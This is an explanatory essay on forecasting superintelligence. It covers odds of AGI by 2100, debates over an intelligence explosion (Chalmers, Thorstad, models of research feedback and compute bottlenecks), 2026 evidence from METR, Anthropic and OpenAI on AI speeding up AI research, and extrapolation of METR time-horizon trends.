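The routes aren't independent, because they share causes of success and failure. Suppose science and computing are equally likely to advance quickly all century or to stagnate, and that each of three routes has a 70% chance of success if they advance and a 10% chance if they stagnate. Each route then has a 40% chance overall. The chance that at least one succeeds is 97% with fast progress and 27% with stagnation, which averages 62%. Treating the routes as independent would overstate that chance by 16 percentage points.

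Whether brain emulation could succeed where machine learning might fail depends mostly on the reason for the failure. A world war or a permanent end to falling computing prices would probably stop emulation too, since it needs enormous amounts of computation. But if machine learning fails because nobody understands intelligence well enough, emulation is a real alternative, because it copies the brain without requiring anyone to understand how thinking works.

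Yudkowsky made a narrower version of the argument against Cotra's dates. He thought that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a better method before then. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that he was broadly right about earlier dates, but that so far this is because existing methods improved faster than Cotra expected, not because anyone replaced them. Thousands of researchers are already looking for new AI methods, which makes such methods a stronger backup than emulation or enhanced humans.

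### What takes the claim past even odds

The safest premise is that superintelligence is physically possible, but many people who doubt it will arrive this century already accept that. Based on the record of ambitious research, AGI has about a 20% chance of arriving by 2100. Even Davidson's high estimate is 35%, and superintelligence must be less likely than AGI.

Cotra's model gives a probability well above 50% because it adds the premise that developers can reach human-level ability with methods similar to existing ones if they can afford enough computation. Most of the case for expecting superintelligence this century depends on this premise or on someone finding better methods in time. Anyone who rejects both has little reason to assign probabilities much higher than Davidson's.

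By most definitions, no AI system in 2026 is AGI, which by itself lowers the odds. Davidson calculated that if AGI hadn't arrived by 2025, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. But training computation has grown much faster than he assumed, which raises the odds. In his cautious scenario, the largest training run in 2036 used about 2,200 times as much computation as the largest in 2020. At a growth rate of 3.6 times a year, that increase takes six years instead of sixteen.

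More importantly, these systems supply the kind of evidence Davidson left out. In 2020 it was unclear whether training with more computation would keep producing new abilities. Since then, the same broad approach has led to systems that write software, answer expert questions in many fields and produce mathematical proofs. How much this should raise our estimate of the chance of AGI by 2100 depends on how much more likely such systems are in a world that will reach AGI by then than in one that won't.

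Suppose that if AGI arrives by 2100, superintelligence has a 75% chance of following before the century ends. For superintelligence to have even odds this century, AGI must then have a 67% chance of arriving by 2100. Raising Davidson's 20% estimate for AGI to 67% takes evidence that is eight times as likely in a world that reaches AGI by 2100 as in one that doesn't. If the evidence is sixteen times as likely, the chance of AGI rises to 80% and the chance of superintelligence to 60%. If it is only three times as likely, those chances are 43% and 32%, so superintelligence this century is less likely than not.

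A factor of eight or more seems reasonable. If AGI were still more than 74 years away, we would expect to find large areas of mental work where machines had made almost no progress. A few candidates remain, such as learning continuously from experience, but far fewer than in 2020. Herbert Simon's theorem-proving programs also looked like strong evidence in the 1960s, and they misled him. But those programs did one narrow kind of work, while developers now use similar training methods to build systems that do many kinds. The estimate would have to come down if companies increased their computation another thousandfold and the remaining weaknesses hardly changed.

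## How long would the step from human-level AI to superintelligence take?

Turning a forecast for AGI into one for superintelligence requires an estimate of the time between them. Surveyed researchers mostly doubt that two years would be enough but think thirty probably would be. People who expect a much shorter gap usually argue that once AI can do AI research, it will speed up its own improvement.

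### From Good to Chalmers

Good pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that far surpassed people at all such activities would therefore design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones still, leading to what he called an intelligence explosion. He also thought it "fairly probable" that if anyone could build a machine of ordinary human ability, one costing twice as much could be ultraintelligent.

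The philosopher David Chalmers broke the argument into steps. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses three premises:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will soon be superintelligence.

He defines a superintelligence as a system at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. His deadlines are loose, since "before long" means within centuries and "soon" means within decades. His prediction for each step holds only if nothing, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop, prevents it. In 2010, he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but gave it a better than even chance before 2100.

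Whether the second premise holds depends on how people build the first human-level AI. If they train it, they can probably improve the training method and get a more intelligent AI. If they copy a human brain, a more accurate copy won't be more intelligent than the original, so they would have to improve on it in some other way.

For the third premise, Chalmers imagines a chain of machines, each designing a more intelligent successor. The chain reaches superintelligence only if each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. He calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the most promising place to attack the argument. If a 10% gain in intelligence led to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence would level off about 21% above where it began, even if the chain continued forever.

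Chalmers also describes an argument about speed from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. If computers double in speed after every two years of design work, and AI does that work, the first doubling takes two years. The AI designers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and the infinite series ends after four years. Chalmers accepts that physical limits would stop the doublings at some point.

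### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad is willing to assume that AI may approach human intelligence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he disputes that a sustained, accelerating rise would follow until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that a claim of such unusual growth needs very strong evidence, and that its defenders have offered little.

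Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Computer chips improved at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014, but only because the industry put in far more money and people as research became about eighteen times less productive. He thinks AIs doing research would face the same problem, since it comes from the subject and not from who is studying it.

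This is a good objection to the proportionality thesis, but diminishing returns alone don't rule out an explosion. If better AI also means much more AI research, the research could grow faster than the difficulty. In Thorstad's own example, research increased eighteenfold over 43 years, a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of research therefore produced roughly five doublings of transistors, even though every doubling of transistors took more work than the one before.

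Thorstad also warns that one slow step can hold up a whole process. If nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest can't go any faster, the process speeds up only tenfold. Mining materials, building factories and generating power all take time, and he doubts anyone could make them all thousands of times faster overnight. This is a stronger objection, and it comes up again in the dispute about computation below.

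He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computation brought only linear gains in players' Elo ratings. However, whether growth looks linear depends on the scale. Each extra 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Chalmers had noticed the same difficulty, and said the argument is interesting only for a measure of intelligence that matches our ordinary idea of it.

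Thorstad is more persuasive when he criticizes his opponents' evidence. Chalmers had defended the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. A fairly small difference in ability seemed to explain why Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that one example from the earliest days of computing can't show that returns stay high over many generations, and that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Bostrom's 2014 book assumed that hardware and software had improved exponentially under a roughly constant research effort, but the effort spent on chips had grown by a factor of eighteen.

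Even if Thorstad is right about all of this, the step from AGI to superintelligence could still take much less than a century. He points out that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would grow a thousandfold in twenty years, which he doesn't count as an explosion. But a machine a thousand times as intelligent as a person, if intelligence can be measured that way, would easily meet Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence.

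Some replies to Thorstad concede part of his case. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* accepts that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but finds it credible that AI could improve itself enough in a short time to matter for safety. *Rebooting the singularity*, a draft paper that Davidson co-wrote, defends a weak and a strong version of the hypothesis, and argues that the weak one is much easier to support and nearly as worrying.

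### A simple model of the feedback

Economists' models of research relate improvements in software to the amount of research done, so they don't require a measure of intelligence. In these models, software is twice as capable when the same computers can do twice as much with it, for example by running twice as many AI researchers of the same quality.

Let *r* be the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Each doubling of software needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last, because ideas get harder to find. But if AI supplies all the research labour, each doubling of software also doubles the amount of research done per month. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

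If *r* is above 1, this factor is below 1 and progress speeds up. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time, and if *r* is below 1, progress slows down. In each case in the table, the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | First five doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | 20 months | 20 months |
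| 1.2 | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2, 3.8 | 38 months | 55 months |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years | Never |
| 0.7 | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6, 19.7 | 27 years | Never |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as capable. At the recent pace of progress in computation and algorithms combined, developers gain about that much every three years.

The last column follows from the formula and is not a prediction. With *r* = 2, the thirtieth doubling would take about eleven minutes, but an experiment that trains a large model can take weeks. Any given task also requires some minimum amount of computation, so software efficiency can't keep doubling forever. As it approaches that limit, further improvements become scarce and *r* must fall below 1. The finite totals of 20 and 55 months show how soon progress could reach some other limit.

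The length of the first doubling matters as much as *r*. Better algorithms already double what a computer can do about every eight months, so a first doubling of six months would mean that full automation barely speeds up research at first. If full automation made research eight times as fast, the first doubling would take about one month. Ten doublings would then take about six months with *r* = 1.2 and about four years with *r* = 0.7.

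The model also includes no estimate of how many doublings separate AGI from superintelligence. A thousand times as many human-level researchers would still have to design a better mind, and nobody knows how hard that would be.

### Estimates of *r*

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how much work went into some kind of software with how much the software improved. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) conclude from such evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. They wrote it for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

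The value of *r* is uncertain. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Much of the probability is above 1, but the ranges are very wide and include values below 1. This is partly because the data on both research and results are poor. For instance, a company's number of employees is only a rough guide to how much work it puts into algorithms, and some gains in performance come from better data.

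The estimates also change with the statistical method. *Rebooting the singularity* cites work by Ege Erdil and colleagues on linear programming, a kind of software that finds the best plan under a set of constraints. In the comments on the draft, one reader took the central estimate of *r* to be 1.08, but one of the draft's authors replied that the simpler of two methods gave 1.66 and the more complex one 1.58. They agreed that the draft had misplaced a decimal point in the bottom of the 90% range, which should be 0.82 instead of 0.082, so the range runs from 0.82 to 2.42. In the simple model, the bottom of that range implies gradual slowing and the top implies an explosion in under two years.

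All these estimates are based on human researchers, so using them for AI assumes that running twice as many copies is like hiring twice as many people. The same reader doubted this, because copies of one excellent researcher would share her blind spots, and science depends on disagreement between people with different backgrounds. The author answered that copies could retrain and develop different ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring has to accept less and less talented people. Both arguments have merit. A company could also run several different models, which would reduce the problem but probably not remove it.

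### Whether computation is the bottleneck

The model so far includes only labour as an input to research. Researchers also need chips, because they test their ideas by training AI models. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, most of them might spend their time waiting for results.

How much this matters depends on how well labour can replace computation, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is zero, research needs the two in fixed proportions, and extra labour alone achieves nothing. If σ is between 0 and 1, extra labour helps, but only up to a limit. If σ is 1 or above, the gain has no limit. The table illustrates this using economists' standard formula, with equal weight on labour and computation and a fixed supply of chips.

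| σ | Speed-up from 1,000 times as much labour | Speed-up from unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 8 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 32 times | No limit |
| 2 | 266 times | No limit |

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they counted all the computation available for research, σ was about 2.6, which means labour could easily replace computation. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, σ was about zero, which means labour could barely replace computation.

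The two answers differ because the models kept growing. Computation became much cheaper compared with researchers' pay, and companies bought far more of it per researcher, which makes it look easy to substitute computation for researchers. But each full-scale experiment also needed far more computation, so companies could not run many more of them. The right figure depends on whether small experiments are good enough. Researchers test many ideas on small models first, but some that work there fail at a large scale.

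Four companies over a decade is also very little data, and none of them had close to a thousand times the usual labour per chip. Experiments would help more than another statistical model. A company could, for example, give similar research teams very different amounts of computation and compare what they produce.

Better algorithms could help researchers get around a shortage of chips. They have already reduced the computing power that experiments need, and Eth and Davidson suggest that this could continue, so that the same chips run more experiments and run them faster. This works only if researchers don't need ever larger experiments to find the next improvement, and Whitfill and Wu's two estimates conflict on whether they do.

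AI could also choose experiments better. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats this skill, which it calls research taste, as the main source of very fast progress once AI has automated coding. In this model, extra coding ability matters less and less because computation for experiments runs short. But if research taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, progress can keep accelerating without more chips.

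If the supply of chips stops the software feedback, AI could work on improving and producing chips. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops: one in software alone, one that also includes chip technology, and a "full-stack" one in which AI and robots also take over chip production. They expect the last two to start more gradually but think both could become very fast. A long delay at the software stage would therefore make a one-year gap unlikely, but a gap of ten or twenty years would still be quite plausible.

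### What the simulations give

Simulations combine these uncertainties by drawing a random value for each input, thousands of times. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) starts from the moment when AI can do all AI research. It varies the initial speed-up in software progress from 2 to 32 times, *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, and the remaining room for improvement in software from a factor of a million to ten quadrillion (10¹⁶).

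They conclude that software improvements alone would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. Three years of progress beyond AGI might well be enough for superintelligence, but might also produce only a somewhat better AGI.

Those percentages are less certain than they look because they depend on ranges that people had to guess. To estimate how much software could still improve, Davidson asked various people how far it could surpass the brain's efficiency and had others review the answers. In the comments on the LessWrong version, he calls these estimates especially speculative and accepts that the range should be much wider, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely. Wider ranges for the other inputs could also make it more likely that progress hardly speeds up at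 all.

The *AI Futures Model* estimates the time from the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading company's entire coding staff, to superintelligence. It counts an AI as superintelligent when, at virtually all cognitive tasks, its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional. With the settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of its developers, the model gives a 26% chance of reaching superintelligence within one year of the Automated Coder and a 43% chance within three. In other runs, progress slows until the company gets more computation.

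Lifland's own estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI's contribution to designing and making hardware. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo considers it the best model of the subject, but he trusts its estimates of these speeds less than its date for the Automated Coder because so few people have studied what happens afterwards. An Automated Coder could also arrive well before AGI, which would make the gap between AGI and superintelligence shorter than these figures suggest.

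Both groups consider a gap of a year or less a serious possibility, but neither is close to certain. Their results depend mostly on inputs that nobody has measured well, so they are weak evidence against the longer gap that the surveyed researchers expect.

### How the gap changes the forecast

Shifting the AGI curve later by the gap between AGI and superintelligence gives the curve for superintelligence. With a ten-year gap, for example, superintelligence arrives by 2100 only if AGI arrives by 2090. The table applies this shift to two of the AGI forecasts described earlier, the Metaculus crowd's for the near term and that of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel for the century. It assumes that superintelligence always follows AGI after exactly the stated gap, and that each curve rises at a constant rate between its published points.

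| Gap after AGI | Superintelligence by the end of 2030, from Metaculus's AGI dates | Superintelligence by 2100, from the expert panel's AGI dates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 80% |
| 1 year | 41% | 79% |
| 10 years | 0% | 74% |
| 30 years | 0% | 63% |

The difference comes from how steeply each curve rises just before the deadline. The Metaculus curve climbs about nine percentage points a year just before 2030, so even a one-year delay lowers the probability of superintelligence by then by about nine points. The panel's curve climbs only about half a point a year late in the century, because the experts think that AGI, if it arrives this century, will probably arrive long before then.

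Nobody knows exactly how long the step would take, so a forecaster should spread her probability over several possibilities. She might give a 30% chance to one year, 40% to ten years, 20% to thirty years, and 10% to superintelligence not following this century. Combined with the AGI dates in the table, these estimates give a 12% chance of superintelligence by the end of 2030 and a 66% chance by 2100.

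If she then reads the simulations and raises the chance of a one-year gap from 30% to 60%, lowering the chance of a ten-year gap by the same amount, her probability of superintelligence by 2030 doubles to 25%. Her probability for 2100 rises by less than two percentage points. It would change much only if she changed her mind about when AGI arrives or whether superintelligence follows at all. For example, if she learned that AGI would not arrive until 2085, a thirty-year gap would put superintelligence in the next century, and the dispute about *r* would then also affect whether she expects superintelligence this century.

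## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Models of an intelligence explosion usually start from the point when AI can do all AI research. No company has reached that point, but AI already does part of the work. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each let outsiders see some measurements of how much it helps.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR's researchers to study its internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training computation, the history of improvements to algorithms, staff surveys and counts of code. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Mowshowitz quotes their November report at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

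METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Taking all the evidence together, METR judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

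METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but considers that number very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace of progress has doubled, other causes alone would have raised it to 1.2 times its old level. Progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help (2 ÷ 1.2). The same calculation gives about 1.2 times for METR's low estimate of the acceleration (1.3) and about 2.1 times for its high estimate (3).

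The 80% is a judgement, since nobody can observe what Anthropic would have achieved without AI. METR is confident that training computation did not start growing faster, which removes one rival explanation. But hiring more people, buying better data or running more experiments could also have sped up progress. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis does not establish how much AI contributed.

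Readers cannot check METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied the same day that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against its safety policy. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

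An outside review is still worth more than the company's word alone. METR also compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

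### What the 1.9 depends on

The figure would be lower without unreleased models. Anthropic put the acceleration at about 1.7 times in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR got 1.9 by adding newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three newer models that finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, with Claude Mythos in spring 2026, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The internal models make that reading much harder to defend. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify behind that jump to human research, which fits METR's view that causes other than AI mattered more early on.

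METR warns that progress during the comparison period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores rose roughly two to three times as fast as those of other models. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, so more than half of the comparison period came before it. Some of the 1.9 may therefore reflect a change in the type of model rather than help from AI.

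Anthropic was also catching up with its competitors for part of this time, as Naam notes, and it is easier to improve quickly when others have shown what works. Suppose, for example, that Anthropic's models used to gain 8 points a year while the best models from any company gained 14. If Anthropic then multiplied its pace by 1.9, its models would gain about 15 points a year, only slightly more than the best models were already gaining.

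The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI has improved most, so it may exaggerate how much general ability has improved. METR accepts this, but adds that its estimate could also be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

### OpenAI's reports

OpenAI has published more about its researchers' daily work. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), it announced that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

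OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), covers the company's coding agents, AI systems that write and run code over many steps. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those estimated to take four to eight. The daily amount of agent work per researcher also rose, from the equivalent of half an eight-hour workday in May to 5.7 workdays by October.

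The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

These differences make the overall success rate hard to interpret, because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. Suppose they delegated only monitoring, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and this last kind of coding, where they succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring made up a tenth of the tasks in March and half of them in October, overall success would rise from 30% to 52% even if the agents had not improved at either task. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in delegation may explain part of the actual increase.

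Between January and August, OpenAI saw notable growth in the use of agents for monitoring and answering technical questions, which are among the things agents do best. But researchers also delegated more high-level and longer tasks. Among tasks of similar length, delegating harder work would hold down the success rate and hide real improvement. Overall, the changing mix of tasks could have made the agents' improvement look larger or smaller than it was. OpenAI could separate improvement in the agents from changes in their tasks by running October's agents on a fixed sample of March's tasks.

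The pace of progress did not double when success on these tasks did. OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the capabilities index, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Epoch AI's trend for the best models from any company is 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only about 17% higher, and the comparison is rough because OpenAI's models score better on its own version of the index than on the original.

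This doesn't contradict METR's finding, because METR compared Anthropic with its own past, while OpenAI's figure compares one company with an industry trend that had already sped up. But it does mean we can't assume that AI has doubled the pace of progress across the whole industry.

OpenAI has since published a different measure, perplexity, that shows a sharper change. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and then a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. But perplexity leaves out everything developers do after the first stage of training, and that later work produced most of the progress between 2023 and late 2025. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI trends, also suspects that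 the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on little text. Even if the improvement is real, it could have come from more computation or better human ideas.

### Code, productivity and progress

Some of the most striking claims about AI speeding up research concern quantities other than the pace of progress. Anthropic alone has produced three very different numbers:

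| Quantity | Increase | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Code that staff add to Anthropic's products and systems per day | 8 times, from 2021–2024 to spring 2026 | Count by Anthropic |
| Productivity that staff report with the best internal model | About 12 times, compared with having no AI | Informal polls, October 2026 |
| Pace of improvement in Anthropic's models | 1.9 times, compared with before October 2025 | Capabilities index |

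Writing more code does not speed up research by the same amount, because researchers also choose questions, plan experiments and interpret results. AI may also write longer code than a person would for the same job. Still, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) argues that the increase is informative if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. On that assumption, he finds that under standard economic models an eightfold increase in code implies that coding agents have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher can achieve. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

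The dispute is partly about whether code can replace other work. Suppose a researcher spends half her time coding, and her projects always need code and other work in the same proportion. If coding became instantaneous, she could spend all her time on the other work and finish twice as many projects, so she would produce at most twice as much code. A real eightfold increase would mean that researchers now use code in ways that were once not worth the effort, such as testing an idea they would previously have thought through. If code and other work contribute equally and can partly replace each other, the standard formula gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output for eight times the code.

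One reader who replied to Kwa says that, in their experience, people can now test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before, and put less into checking each one. If so, much of the extra code belongs to ideas that fail.

Self-reported productivity is even weaker evidence. METR gave little weight to the polls behind the figure of 12 because staff put little effort into their answers, and because individual productivity gains don't translate directly into equal gains for the company. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. In METR's own 2025 experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved enormously since then, but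 people may not have become much better at judging their own speed. When Anthropic reported that staff felt four times as productive with Mythos, Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, asked exactly what the question had been and how long people had spent answering it.

OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, each person with agents does the work of about 1.7 people. Someone who really was 12 times as productive with agents should be willing to give up more than 90% of the team. The staff were still guessing, and losing people also means losing their knowledge, but having to choose what to give up probably encourages more careful guesses.

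Even an accurate figure for researchers' productivity would overstate the effect on progress, because the supply of chips and the tasks AI can't do still limit progress. For these reasons, OpenAI expected in September that its overall progress would lag behind its figures for code and experiments. Its researchers were running more experiments than ever in August, but they also had much more computing power than in 2025.

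### Benchmarks and real work

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks make AI look far better at research than it is. He used data from Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of real research tasks that their agents complete 80% of the time. His estimates were about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, after he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for vague or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on the capabilities index and METR's time horizons were 41 times longer than his for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. He also found that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October.

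Naam is right that benchmark tasks are unusually tidy. They come with clear instructions and an automatic way to check the answer, while a researcher's request often has neither. Part of the gap also comes from how METR times its tasks. It uses generally skilled programmers, and an expert who already knows the project might need only a tenth as long. That could explain a factor of ten, which would still leave benchmarks overstating the length by three or four times.

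Agents might also look better at a lower success rate than the 80% he chose. OpenAI's agents fall below 80% on tasks longer than about 15 minutes, but they still complete nearly half of tasks that take two to four hours. Their success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, which suggests that many failures have causes other than length, such as missing context. An agent that fails half the time can still save a researcher days of work if she can spot the failures quickly, but it saves her very little if checking takes almost as long as doing the task. OpenAI's researchers do complain about having to review poor work closely.

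Whether the gap keeps growing matters most for forecasts. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the length of real tasks doubled every four months, it would reach today's benchmark estimates in about 20 months. The delay will grow if real tasks lengthen more slowly than benchmark tasks, as Naam found at OpenAI. But he had only a few months of data from one company, and the same changes in delegation that affected the success rates also affected his data.

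### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

Together, the two companies' data show that agents now do a substantial amount of real research and that researchers value them highly. The data also make it likely that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic, though perhaps by much less than a factor of two. They do not show how much AI has sped up progress at OpenAI, or whether the effect will keep growing.

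Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on whether AI's help grows faster than research gets harder. Suppose AI makes research 1.7 times as fast today and will make it 2.4 times as fast in a year. If each step of progress also takes 50% more work by then, progress will be 2.4 ÷ 1.5, or 1.6, times as fast as it would be today without AI. That is slightly slower than today's 1.7, even though AI is helping more. If AI instead makes research 3 times as fast, progress will be 2 times as fast and will still be accelerating.

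In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduced a paper on METR's website that models how AI may accelerate AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. One year in which Anthropic's progress nearly doubled isn't enough to settle that, because a one-time boost and the start of an explosion would look the same so far. Growing budgets make the test harder, since a self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue even if a company stopped adding staff and chips.

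METR saw no sign that a shortage of algorithms, computation or data would halt progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in that conclusion, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks.

The share of research that AI leads is another possible indicator. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on AI research and development. Mowshowitz quotes his projection that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But this extrapolation can't show how long the last and hardest tasks will take.

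Choosing what to investigate may be one of those tasks. OpenAI's researchers said that people came up with all the main ideas they named behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Researchers who worked on the first stage of training GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

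## Why do some forecasters now expect superintelligence within a few years?

Forecasters who expect superintelligence by about 2030 usually extend a trend in AI's abilities to the point where AI could take over AI research, and expect progress to speed up sharply after that. The most detailed of these forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. In 2025 the group moved its dates later, and in 2026 it moved them much earlier. Several other prominent people have also moved their dates earlier since METR reported on Anthropic in November.

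### The time-horizon trend

METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. Models tend to fail more often at tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to each model's results to find the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon has even odds of finishing a task that would take a skilled person an hour, though the model may not work for an hour itself.

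METR estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 3.5 hours. In spring 2026, it put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more. Horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but since 2024 they have doubled about every three or four months.

Extrapolating the trend requires only a starting point, a target and a doubling time. The table starts from 16 hours in March 2026. A working year, about 2,000 hours, is 125 times as long, or seven doublings away.

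| Doubling time | One-month task (167 hours) | One-year task (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 4 months | Spring 2027 | July 2028 |
| 7 months | Early 2028 | April 2030 |

Shortening the doubling time from seven months to four moves the date for the one-year task 21 months earlier. The starting point matters less. If Mythos Preview's true horizon was 32 hours, each date would come one doubling earlier, or at most seven months. The faster rate has held for less time, though, and some of the speedup may be a one-time gain from the switch to reasoning models.

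Each doubling may also be easier than the last, and so take less time. AI Futures Project argues that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so the horizon must at some point become infinite, which can't happen if the doubling time stays constant. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The horizon then reaches a year after 21 months instead of 28, and becomes infinite after 40 months. Nobody has enough data to tell whether the doubling time is shrinking by 10% with each doubling, by 2% or not at all.

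METR can no longer measure the time horizons of the best models well, and it calls values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Measuring a model's horizon requires tasks long enough that the model often fails, but the best models now succeed at most of METR's tasks. Adding longer tasks is expensive because finding out how long each one takes means paying skilled people to work on it for weeks. This makes the trend harder to check at a time when forecasts depend on its next few doublings.

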